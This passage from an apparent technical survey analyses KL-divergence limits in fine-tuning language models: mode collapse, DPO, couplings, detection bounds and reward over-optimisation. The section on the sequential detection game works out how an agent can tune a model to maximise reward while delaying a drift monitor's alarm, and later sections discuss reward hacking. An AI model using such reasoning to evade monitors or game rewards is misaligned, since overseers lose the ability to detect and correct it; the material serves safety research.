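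New outputs raise KL(tuned ‖ reference) much more. In a simulation with normal distributions, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) moved 5% of a model's probability to a new cluster six standard deviations from the reference's average. When the model also had a small harmless shift, the cluster raised KL(tuned ‖ reference) from 0.043 to 0.745 nats, but raised KL(reference ‖ tuned) only from 0.043 to 0.094. When the harmless shift was larger, the same cluster raised KL(tuned ‖ reference) from 2.00 to 2.62 nats, an increase of only 31%. A developer who looked only at the total could easily mistake the new cluster for more harmless drift.

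Many researchers blame this asymmetry for mode collapse, in which a tuned model keeps returning to a few kinds of answer. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues this too, and explains that the usual direction is still used because estimating it requires only samples from the model in training, whereas the opposite direction, towards the ideal distribution, is intractable.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the target itself. In the tilted distribution, the relative probability of two answers a and b is

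(P_ref(a) / P_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

When β is small, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example of weak regularisation, scoring 0.01 lower than another answer reduces an answer's relative probability by a factor of 22,000, so a training run that reaches this target perfectly will have collapsed. They also found that using the KL in the opposite direction as the penalty leads to a different family of targets, which may be no more varied.

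This undercuts the claim in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the exact solution gives every answer a non-zero probability. That probability is non-zero, but it can be as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰, too small for the answer to appear in practice. For the same reason, Korbak and colleagues' explanation of diversity holds only when β is large compared with the differences in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the collapse to reward maximisation and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune.

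When two answers earn equal rewards, as correct answers do in RLVR, the exponential factor is 1, so they keep their reference proportions at any β. Suppose the reference solves a problem by a common method 10% of the time and by a rare one 0.1% of the time. At a small β, the exact solution uses the common method about 99% of the time and the rare one about 1%, so both become about ten times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this 99-to-1 split as a failure of diversity.

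Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe as a paradox the finding that RLVR often makes models better at solving problems in one attempt but worse when they get several. On any prompt where training reaches the exact solution to the penalised objective, the chance of a correct answer can't fall below the base model's, so several independent attempts can't do worse either. The decline must come from something else, such as training without a penalty, incomplete optimisation or effects that spill over from other prompts.

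GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but unlikely answers until all good answers are equally likely in the target distribution. In their experiments on language and chemistry models, this improved variety without lowering quality. But the bonus is β times the logarithm of how many times rarer the answer is than a common good one, so it grows without limit as answers get rarer. The exp(R/β) cap therefore no longer applies to answers that the reward model scores as good, including rare ones that it scores too highly.

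### Whether training enforces the limit

The identity for the exact solution also implies that if training stops Δ short of the objective's maximum, the model's KL divergence from the tilted distribution is Δ/β. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01 leaves the model 0.1 nats away. The table above then applies with the tilted distribution in place of the reference, so an event that the exact solution would produce once in a million answers may occur 1.2% of the time. A shortfall of 0.1 allows 9.5%. A model can therefore score close to the maximum and still exceed the ratio cap many times over.

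Developers rarely know the shortfall, because Z can depend heavily on rare answers with high rewards. They may also be unable to eliminate it, since the network may not be able to represent the tilted distribution, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Getting close to the exact solution in total variation may not help either. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that a model can be close by that measure and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference.

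The exact solution satisfies the ratio cap on each training prompt separately, but the penalty averages over prompts. An average divergence of 0.1 nats over 10,000 prompts could come from 1,000 nats on one prompt and none on the others. The objective contains no penalty for prompts that never appear in training, so drift on those prompts depends on how the network generalises.

Some developers also change the reference during training. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) describes ProRL, which periodically replaces the reference with a newer version of the model. If two successive runs each reach the exact solution for the same reward, the result is the same as one run with β halved. At β = 0.1, this raises the cap measured from the original reference from 22,000 to about 485 million.

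### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. It relies on the formula for the tilted distribution. If a model matched that distribution exactly, the difference in reward between two answers would equal β times the difference in their log density ratios, because log Z cancels. The Bradley–Terry model converts a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. DPO adjusts the language model so that its density ratios predict the recorded preferences.

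DPO is derived from the RLHF objective but may not inherit the same limits on drift. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO finds the RLHF solution if the network can represent the one that the true reward implies. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs people compared. In their example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has one adjustable parameter. Raising the first answer's probability necessarily lowers the second's. If most comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO makes the first more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely, and average reward falls below the starting model's. This happens even with unlimited, noise-free data from the Bradley–Terry model.

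Song and colleagues identify a problem that bears more directly on drift. DPO's loss depends only on answers in the preference data, so it can't stop the model from giving a high probability to answers the data leave out, and KL(tuned ‖ reference) can be infinite. RLHF samples from the model as it trains, so it can detect and penalise such answers when they appear. To guarantee that DPO finds a near-optimal model, Song and colleagues have to assume that no model under consideration exceeds a fixed density ratio, but a safety argument would need to prove that limit.

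Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods have the same objective only if the exact RLHF solution gives each preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model favours the rejected answer too strongly for the reward to overcome. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, it failed for 45.5% of pairs. The reward shifted the log-probability difference between the two answers by 0.20 on average, while that difference under the reference model had a standard deviation of 46.69. Much of that spread probably reflects length and wording, since these are probabilities of whole answers.

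The condition matters less than whether the data record disagreement about which answer is better. Yang and colleagues accept that DPO's algebra holds whether or not a pair meets the condition. They attribute the divergence between the methods to DPO's loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, but this is equally true of pairs that meet the condition. If 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the loss at β = 0.1 is lowest when A's density ratio is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times B's, which is also the RLHF solution. If the data contain only one vote, for A, the loss has no minimum, and only early stopping or the limits of the network keep the ratio finite.

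## How often two models can be made to agree, and how soon they can be told apart

A third form of the safety argument is based on running the two models side by side. If the tuned model and the reference almost always write the same answer, the tuned model will rarely do something the reference would not have done. How often they match depends on how their random sampling is coordinated. A coupling samples from both models jointly while preserving each model's distribution, and a maximal coupling makes their outputs agree as often as possible.

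### A coupling on two words

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words. The reference model writes "yes" with probability 0.7 and the tuned model with probability 0.5, so their total variation distance is 0.2. If the two models sample independently, they agree only half the time (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5).

The models agree more often if both use the same random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The reference writes "yes" when u is below 0.7, and the tuned model does so when u is below 0.5. Each model still writes each word with the right frequency, and the two differ only when u falls between 0.5 and 0.7, so they agree 80% of the time.

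No coupling can make the models agree more often than this. They can both write "yes" with probability at most 0.5, the tuned model's probability of "yes", and both write "no" with probability at most 0.3, the reference's probability of "no", so they agree with probability at most 0.8. For larger vocabularies, the limit is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference, so this total is 1 minus the total variation distance. In the ladder example it is 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.77.

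A coupling gives the safety argument an additive bound. The tuned model's answer can belong to an event E only if the reference's answer does too or the two answers differ, so

P_tuned(E) ≤ P_ref(E) + total variation distance

For the dangerous ladder answer, this bound allows a probability of up to 1% + 23% = 24%. If an event has a reference probability of one in a million, the distance makes up nearly all of the bound unless it is also close to one in a million.

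### Speculative decoding as a working coupling

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by using a small one to draft its text. *TVP* (2026) sets out the standard rule. If the draft model gave its proposed token probability q and the large model gives it p, the sampler accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p exceeds q. After a rejection, the sampler discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference. The final text follows the large model's distribution exactly. On average, a drafted token is accepted with probability 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions.

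Suppose the reference model in the two-word example drafts words for the tuned model to accept or reject. The tuned model always accepts "no" and accepts "yes" five times in seven, so it accepts 0.3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 80% of drafts. Every rejected "yes" is replaced with "no", which raises the share of "no" to the required 50%.

*A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that no algorithm of this type can accept tokens more often and still preserve the large model's distribution. A simpler check would sample from the large model separately and accept the draft only if the two tokens matched. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) notes that this can reject drafts even when both models are the same, so comparing independent samples is a poor test of how close two models are.

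A developer could therefore measure drift by having the reference model draft tokens for the tuned model and recording the acceptance rate. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026), a study of decoding speed, logged about 39 million drafts checked by the open model Qwen3-8B. The acceptance rates predicted by the formula from the two models' probabilities were within 0.0009 of the actual rates. But a sampler reaches the later tokens of a draft only after accepting the earlier ones, which happens mostly where the text is easy to predict. Raw acceptance rates at those later positions make the models look closer than they are, so the study compared positions at equal levels of uncertainty.

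The two samplers don't need access to each other's probabilities. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) gives both the same list of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each sampler adds a transformed version of these numbers to its own log-probabilities and picks the token with the highest total. In tests, the models agreed nearly as often as under standard speculative decoding. On the ladder question, the two models agree 75% of the time with this method, and the maximum is 77%.

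Coupling is also related to the earlier result that choosing an answer from n draws can multiply any answer's probability by at most n. *SpecTr* (2023) calculates how often a large model's output can be made to match one of several drafts when the vocabulary has only two words. In the yes-or-no example, the output can always match one of two drafts, so the large model gives no event more than twice the probability that the draft model does. For realistic vocabularies, *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) describes maximal couplings with several drafts as intractable, and engineers use approximations.

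### Agreement along a whole answer

Suppose that, whenever the two models have written the same text so far, they agree on the next token with probability 0.99. The chance that they agree throughout a 500-token answer is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%. For a 90% chance of complete agreement, they would have to agree on each token with probability 0.9998.

This guarantee can be exact. If the tuned model gives 1% of its probability at every step to tokens the reference never uses, 99.3% of its answers will contain at least one such token, so no coupling can make the two models' answers agree more than 0.7% of the time. In other cases, the guarantee is far too pessimistic. Suppose the reference picks between two words with equal probability at every step and the tuned model picks the first with probability 0.51. The distance per token is again 0.01, but the distance between whole answers is only about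 0.18. A coupling that chooses whole answers jointly could therefore make them agree about 82% of the time, although with one that works token by token, the answers almost always differ somewhere.

The first disagreement may not matter. One model may write "Run hot water" and the other "Use hot water", and then both give the same advice. But if one writes "yes" and the other "no", the rest of their answers may have nothing in common. The coupling bound treats both cases as total failures because it counts every differing answer as potentially harmful.

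Once the two models pick different tokens, each continues from a different text. If the 0.99 figure holds for every possible preceding text, the reference would still pick the same next token as the tuned model 99% of the time when given the tuned model's text. This is little reassurance if that text is already harmful, because the reference may readily continue a harmful text that it would rarely have started itself. A figure measured only on the reference's own answers gives no information about agreement on texts that the reference would rarely have produced.

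### Compounding errors in imitation

Researchers who train robots and vehicles from demonstrations have long worried about the same problem. A self-driving car makes a small steering error, reaches a position the human driver never visited, and steers even worse from there.

Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step of the expert's path, and an error can lose it up to 1 point at that step and every later step. The chance that it has erred by step h is at most hε. Over H steps, the expected loss is therefore at most ε(1 + 2 + … + H), or εH(H + 1)/2. With one error per 10,000 steps and a 500-step task, the bound is about 12.5 points. If the imitator recovered from each error immediately, the expected loss would be at most 0.05 points.

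Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length, and gave a three-state example where it does. One remedy is to let the imitator act and ask the expert what to do in the situations the imitator reaches. Doing so reduces the growth to roughly linear when errors are easy to recover from.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary training on demonstrations can also avoid the quadratic growth if it uses the log-loss, the standard loss for language models. The log-losses of the separate steps add up to minus the log-probability of the whole demonstration, so training fits entire sequences. With a finite set of candidate models, n demonstrations and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

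8R × log(2 × number of candidates / δ) / n

where R is the range of the total reward. The number of steps does not appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, the loss is at most 1.5% of R for a task of any length. If reward accrues at every step, R itself grows with length, and the loss grows linearly.

The proof uses the probability that the imitator and the expert disagree anywhere in a sequence. This probability is the same whichever of them generates the sequence, because their sequences are identical until the first disagreement. The proof therefore doesn't need the step that normally multiplies the error by the length of the task.

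The result requires that one of the candidate models match the expert exactly and that the same parameters serve every step, as they do in language models. Human writers vary, and for variable experts the loss can shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. With reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. That number still doesn't depend on length when R is fixed, as it is when each answer gets one score. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not increase the loss after they scaled reward for length. Small language-generation experiments gave a similar but less clear result.

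Guarantees about rare harm would also take an impractical number of demonstrations. If every possible setting of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters counts as a candidate, the natural logarithm of the number of candidates is about 11 billion. The bound is then vacuous without tens of billions of demonstrations. Even with a million candidates, guaranteeing that a harm occurs at most one time in a million would take about 150 million demonstrations.

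If no candidate matches the expert exactly, the error can again grow with sequence length. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measured error by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all sequences of the squared difference between the square roots of their probabilities. They constructed cases with sequences of H tokens where some candidate is within ε² of the expert, but log-loss training picks one whose distance is on the order of ε²H. If the best candidate's distance is 0.001, the trained model's could be around 0.5 on a 500-token task. They proved that no objective that adds up separate losses for each token can avoid this factor of H in general. A different estimator can avoid it, but is impractical to compute. This seems the more realistic case for language models, because no network is likely to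 represent the distribution of human writing exactly.

### From KL divergence to total variation

KL divergence accumulates over a text more gently than disagreement does in the example with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51. Each token there adds 0.0002 nats, so 500 tokens add 0.1. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on total variation:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

At 0.1 nats the limit is 0.22, so some coupling makes the models agree on at least 78% of whole answers. This is the square-root bound from the previous section, and it becomes useless at 2 nats, where it reaches 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses alongside Pinsker's, stays below 1 for any finite divergence:

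total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

| KL divergence, nats | Pinsker's limit on total variation | Bretagnolle–Huber limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.930 |
| 5 | none | 0.997 |
| 10 | none | 0.99998 |

*On f-Divergences* (2018) gives 1.594 nats as the KL divergence below which Pinsker's limit is tighter than the Bretagnolle–Huber limit, and above which it is looser. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves another version of the Bretagnolle–Huber limit, in which the two models can be made to agree with probability at least 0.69 × e^(−KL). At 5 nats, this version raises the guaranteed agreement from 0.34% to 0.47%.

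The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is of little use for bounding rare harms, even though its limit never quite reaches 1. At 5 nats, it would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to 99.7%, while the exact calculation in the previous section gives a maximum of 41%. The inequality is more useful for finding a minimum KL divergence between two models that have been shown to be far apart in total variation.

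### Detectors as proof of distance

A classifier that tells two sources of text apart gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between them. If its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each source, is a, then the distance is at least 2a − 1. For example, a classifier that flags 98% of model texts and 4% of human texts has a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Being flagged is an event whose probability differs by 0.94 between the sources, so their total variation distance is at least 0.94.

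*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared human texts with continuations by base models and their fine-tuned versions. All three started from the same human-written openings, in five genres, and had similar lengths. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, separated fine-tuned from human text with average accuracies of 0.982 and 0.909, which imply distances of at least 0.96 and 0.82 respectively.

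The averages hide Pangram's low score on scientific abstracts, which was only 0.60, compared with at least 0.98 in the other four genres. A score of 0.60 shows only that the distance is at least 0.20. If the five genres counted equally, the average would be 0.915, for a distance of at least 0.83. Even at that distance, the coupling bound rules out little about what a tuned model writes that people don't.

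The detectors also separate tuned models from their base models. Pangram flagged 98.5% of fine-tuned outputs and 9.2% of base outputs, which implies a distance of at least 0.89 and a KL divergence of at least 1.9 nats. Part of this gap arises because the fine-tuned models received instructions in chat format, while the base models received plain text to continue. When Anand and colleagues gave both the same plain text, the gap in detection rates was 90 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, 51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 31 for Qwen2.5-7B. They also filtered out incoherent base outputs, so the distances apply only to the filtered text.

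One detector's failure to tell a model's text from human text doesn't show that the two are close, because another detector may succeed. The detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) identified text from the base version of OLMo-3-7B with 97.3% accuracy, and text from some of its fine-tuned versions with 100%, so Pangram's 9.2% doesn't establish that base models write almost like people. If the 97.3% is a balanced accuracy, the base model's distance from human writing was at least about 0.95 on that test.

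### The sequential detection game

A detector that judges one text at a time may miss a small drift that becomes obvious over many texts. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of fine-tuning around how long such drift takes to detect.

Their monitor expects responses from the reference model but suspects that someone has substituted a tuned one. After each response, it multiplies a running total by the tuned model's probability for that response divided by the reference's. It raises the alarm when the total reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. If the responses really come from the reference, each factor averages 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If they come from the tuned model, the logarithm of the total grows by the KL divergence per response on average. The alarm therefore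 comes after about

log(1/α) / KL(tuned ‖ reference)

responses. No test with the same limit on false alarms that is certain to detect the tuned model eventually can have a shorter average wait than this. With α = 0.05, the tuned model in the ladder table, at 0.14 nats, would last about 21 answers.

The formula is accurate only when α is very small, because the total can jump well past the threshold in a single response. This matters when harmful answers are rare. For example, a tuned model might match the reference except that it raises the probability of one harmful answer from one in a million to 1.2%, a divergence of 0.1 nats. The formula gives 30 responses, but the total falls slightly with every ordinary answer and jumps only with a harmful one, so the alarm comes at the first harmful answer, after about 83 responses on average.

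In the game, an agent deploys a tuned model and collects a reward for each response until the monitor stops it. Harris and colleagues assume that the reference earns a negative average reward and that some other model earns a positive one. The agent's expected total is the average reward multiplied by the number of responses before the alarm, so it does best by maximising

average reward / KL(tuned ‖ reference)

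If β* is the highest achievable ratio of average reward to KL divergence, no model's average reward can exceed β* times its KL divergence, and the best model's average reward equals that product. The best model therefore also maximises average reward − β* × KL, which is the RLHF objective with β set to β*. The agent should deploy the tilted distribution for β*, and the monitor should test for it. Here β is the reward the agent gains for each nat of evidence it gives the monitor.

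In the ladder question, the faulty rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 3. Subtracting 1.5 from each makes the reference's average reward −0.17, and the best β is then 1.65. With that β, the probability of the dangerous answer rises from 1% to 2.5%, the KL divergence is 0.09 nats, and the monitor stops the agent after about 33 answers. A greedier agent with β set to 0.1 would give the dangerous answer almost every time, and the monitor would usually stop it after one answer.

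To find β*, Harris and colleagues train a model at a trial value of β and estimate its average reward minus β times its KL divergence. A positive result means β is too small, and a negative result means it is too large. Each round halves the remaining range, so the number of training runs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The guarantee assumes that every run reaches the exact tilted distribution.

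The developer still has a choice to make under this method, because β* depends on how much is subtracted from the rewards. Harris and colleagues subtract the reference's average plus a margin, which they interpret as the smallest improvement worth training for. In the ladder example, raising the margin from 0.17 to 0.67 lowers β* to 0.26 and raises the probability of the dangerous answer to 49%.

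Experiments with the method used Qwen3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, with the single prompt "Once upon a time" and a reward for longer responses. Another language model judged whether the stories remained coherent. The search for β* found models near the bend in the trade-off curve, where further length starts to reduce coherence much more. For Qwen3-8B, an equal number of runs on a preset grid of β values produced models closer to the extremes. For Llama-3.2-1B, the grid traced the curve, but a developer would still have had to choose a point on it.

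In the second experiment, a hypothetical company charges by the token and secretly tunes an open model to write longer answers. An auditor knows the reference model and the company's incentive but doesn't have the tuned model, so it trains its own version and uses that in the test instead. The table gives the number of responses before detection, averaged over 100 trials at α = 0.05, with false-alarm rates in brackets.

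| Model and margin | Test using the company's actual model | Auditor's own version | Mixture of grid models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.00 (0%) | 1.08 (0%) | 1.02 (9%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 2.49 (4%) | 6.61 (6%) | 20.36 (20%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 1.89 (3%) | 5.31 (1%) | 9.47 (15%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 1.75 (4%) | 4.40 (3%) | 6.23 (9%) |

The auditor's test was slower than one using the company's actual model, but on Llama-3.2-1B it was faster than the mixture. The mixture's false-alarm rates are surprising, since an average of likelihood ratios should stay within the same 5% limit.

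Detection this fast implies substantial drift. The test detected Qwen3-8B on the first response in every trial when it used the actual tuned model, so the model's divergence from the reference was probably at least 3 nats per response. A divergence of 3 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 26%. The same reasoning gives at least 1.2 to 1.7 nats for Llama-3.2-1B. These models had a β near the theoretically recommended value for an agent trying to avoid detection.

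It also helped the auditor to know that the company had tuned its model for length. Harris and colleagues prove that the auditor's test eventually detects any model that is closer, in KL divergence, to the auditor's version than to the reference. A model tuned for something else might not meet that condition. Its responses could then lower the test's running total on average, and the auditor might never detect it.

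## Whether staying close to the reference protects quality

A limit on drift could guarantee two things. The first, which the last three sections examined, is that outputs that are rare under the reference stay rare. The second is that answers don't get worse, by the standard people care about, as the training score rises. Quality can fall in this way even if no single answer is dangerous. For example, a summarisation model might drift towards long, confident summaries that the reward model scores highly but readers dislike.

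*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the reference's behaviour. The correlation may disappear once the model moves away from that behaviour. Optimising the proxy can then leave the model with a lower true reward than the reference, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

### The over-optimisation curves

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against a proxy and tracked how the gold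 model scored its answers.

The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of KL(tuned ‖ reference), and set the reference's average gold score to zero. The curves they fitted were

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the reference's level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, best-of-n peaks at 1.6 nats (n of about 12) with a gain of 0.63 standard deviations of the gold score. By 6.25 nats (n of about 1,400), it is no better than a single draw from the reference.

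Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a drift of about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small drift because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Larger proxies and more data generally improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance.

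The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would, and it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty determines how far a model drifts from the reference without raising the gold score it gets at a given divergence.

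A KL limit that is safe for one method doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference model in KL than best-of-n did before producing the same gains or the same damage. Some changes to a model increase KL without affecting either the proxy reward or the true reward, and a targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while staying within a small KL limit.

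The models in these experiments are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

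### The square-root limit on reward

Both scores rise roughly in proportion to the square root of KL at first. Mroueh showed that no training algorithm can raise a reward by more than a fixed multiple of the square root of KL if the reward's tails under the reference are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof. Suppose the reference's rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let K be the KL divergence. The identity for the exact RLHF solution, from the section on average divergence, implies that for any positive number t

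t × (tuned model's average reward − μ) ≤ K + log(reference's average of exp(t(r − μ)))

For a normal distribution, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest when t is √(2K)/σ, so

gain ≤ σ × √(2K)

Best-of-64 sampling has a divergence from the reference model of at most 3.17 nats, so if rewards are normally distributed, it can raise the average reward by at most 2.52 standard deviations. The actual gain is 2.34 standard deviations. The tilted distribution, which reweights the reference model's outputs exponentially by reward, reaches the limit exactly, and doubling its gain takes four times the divergence. If the reward distribution has somewhat heavier tails, which fall off roughly exponentially, Mroueh's limit has an extra term proportional to the divergence.

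Mroueh's bound also limits how far quality can fall, which is the closest a KL limit comes to guaranteeing quality. If true quality has thin tails under the reference, the tuned model's average can't fall by more than σ√(2K), however bad the reward model is. The maximum fall is 0.45 standard deviations at 0.1 nats and 3.2 at 5 nats. A drop of 3.2 would make the average answer as bad as the worst one in 1,300 of the reference's.

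To explain the peak in the gold score, Mroueh assumes that the proxy increasingly overrates answers as the model drifts. He then lowers the upper bound on true reward by a term proportional to a KL divergence. The resulting bound resembles the best-of-n curve, but its decline comes from the assumption, and a falling upper bound doesn't prove that true reward falls.

Aouad and colleagues extend the ceiling to take account of how much preference data there is. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true quality, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data reveal nothing about the others, so the gain can't exceed what someone could get by picking the best of those 2pM:

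gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

With 300,000 comparisons and p of 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4. Drifting further than 6.4 nats can't raise the ceiling above 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises these figures only to 8.7 nats and 4.2 standard deviations, so a sensible KL budget grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Under both best-of-n and tilting, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score and fitted better than the alternatives. The formula levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, because it describes the most a policy could gain from the data, whereas a real proxy can also give high scores to bad answers that the data never covered.

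### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The square-root ceiling depends on the measured reward having a thin tail under the reference. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as true utility plus an error. It shows that if the measured reward has a heavy tail under the reference, a tuned model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

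The construction takes all outputs with a measured reward above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. Everything else keeps its relative proportions. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because a probability of c/t goes to outputs worth at least t. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) × log((c/t) / P_ref(reward > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks towards zero as t grows. The table shows this for a reference whose chance of exceeding a reward of t is 1/t³.

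| Threshold t | Reference's probability of exceeding t | Tuned model's probability | Rise in average reward | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.01% | 1,500 | 0.0038 |

If the tail were exponential instead, with a chance of e⁻ᵗ, the first row would require 9.9 nats, and raising the threshold at the same c would not reduce that amount.

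This reward need not reflect any gain in true utility. If true utility has thin tails, Mroueh's bound limits its change in the second row to 0.07 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic because all the apparent improvement is error, even though average utility hardly falls. The model behaves like the reference except in one answer out of 10,000, so a developer who samples a few hundred answers would probably not notice the difference.

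This part of the theory needs no assumption about how error and utility are related, but the reassuring part does. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent, both have thin tails, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. They think real reward models violate independence, and it isn't enough to require instead that errors average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores answers perfectly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from average, and adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores can't push average quality past 1 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but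 it works out to 1).

Dependence between the proxy's error and the gold score also seems to be the best explanation for the falling gold scores. Gao and colleagues showed that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, optimising the proxy wastes some effort on the noise but never lowers the gold score. The gold score did fall, so at least one of these assumptions must have been wrong. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the outputs with the largest errors also have features that people dislike.

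Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The 7-billion-parameter Starling model's scores on 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were a smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings were ambiguous because of one outlier. They also searched directly for strings that Starling rated highly. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that a model writing it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

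A sample of 16,000 outputs can't show the shape of the tail beyond about one output in 16,000, but every row of the table relies on outputs of one in a billion or rarer. The search can find rarer outputs than the sample, but it covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is unlikely for these two models under ordinary optimisation, but they can't rule it out for other models.

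Training also might not find such a policy even where one exists. Under a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues expect reward and KL to grow together, which could still raise true utility. They are more worried about a developer who caps KL or adjusts the penalty to hit a target KL, since a model that has reached the cap or target can still raise its reward by making rare hacks more extreme. A bounded reward removes the problem, and RLVR's rewards of 1 and 0 are bounded. But bounding can cause harm in some settings. For example, a clipped reward could give a share-trading agent no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming enormous.

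### Penalising the square of the ratio

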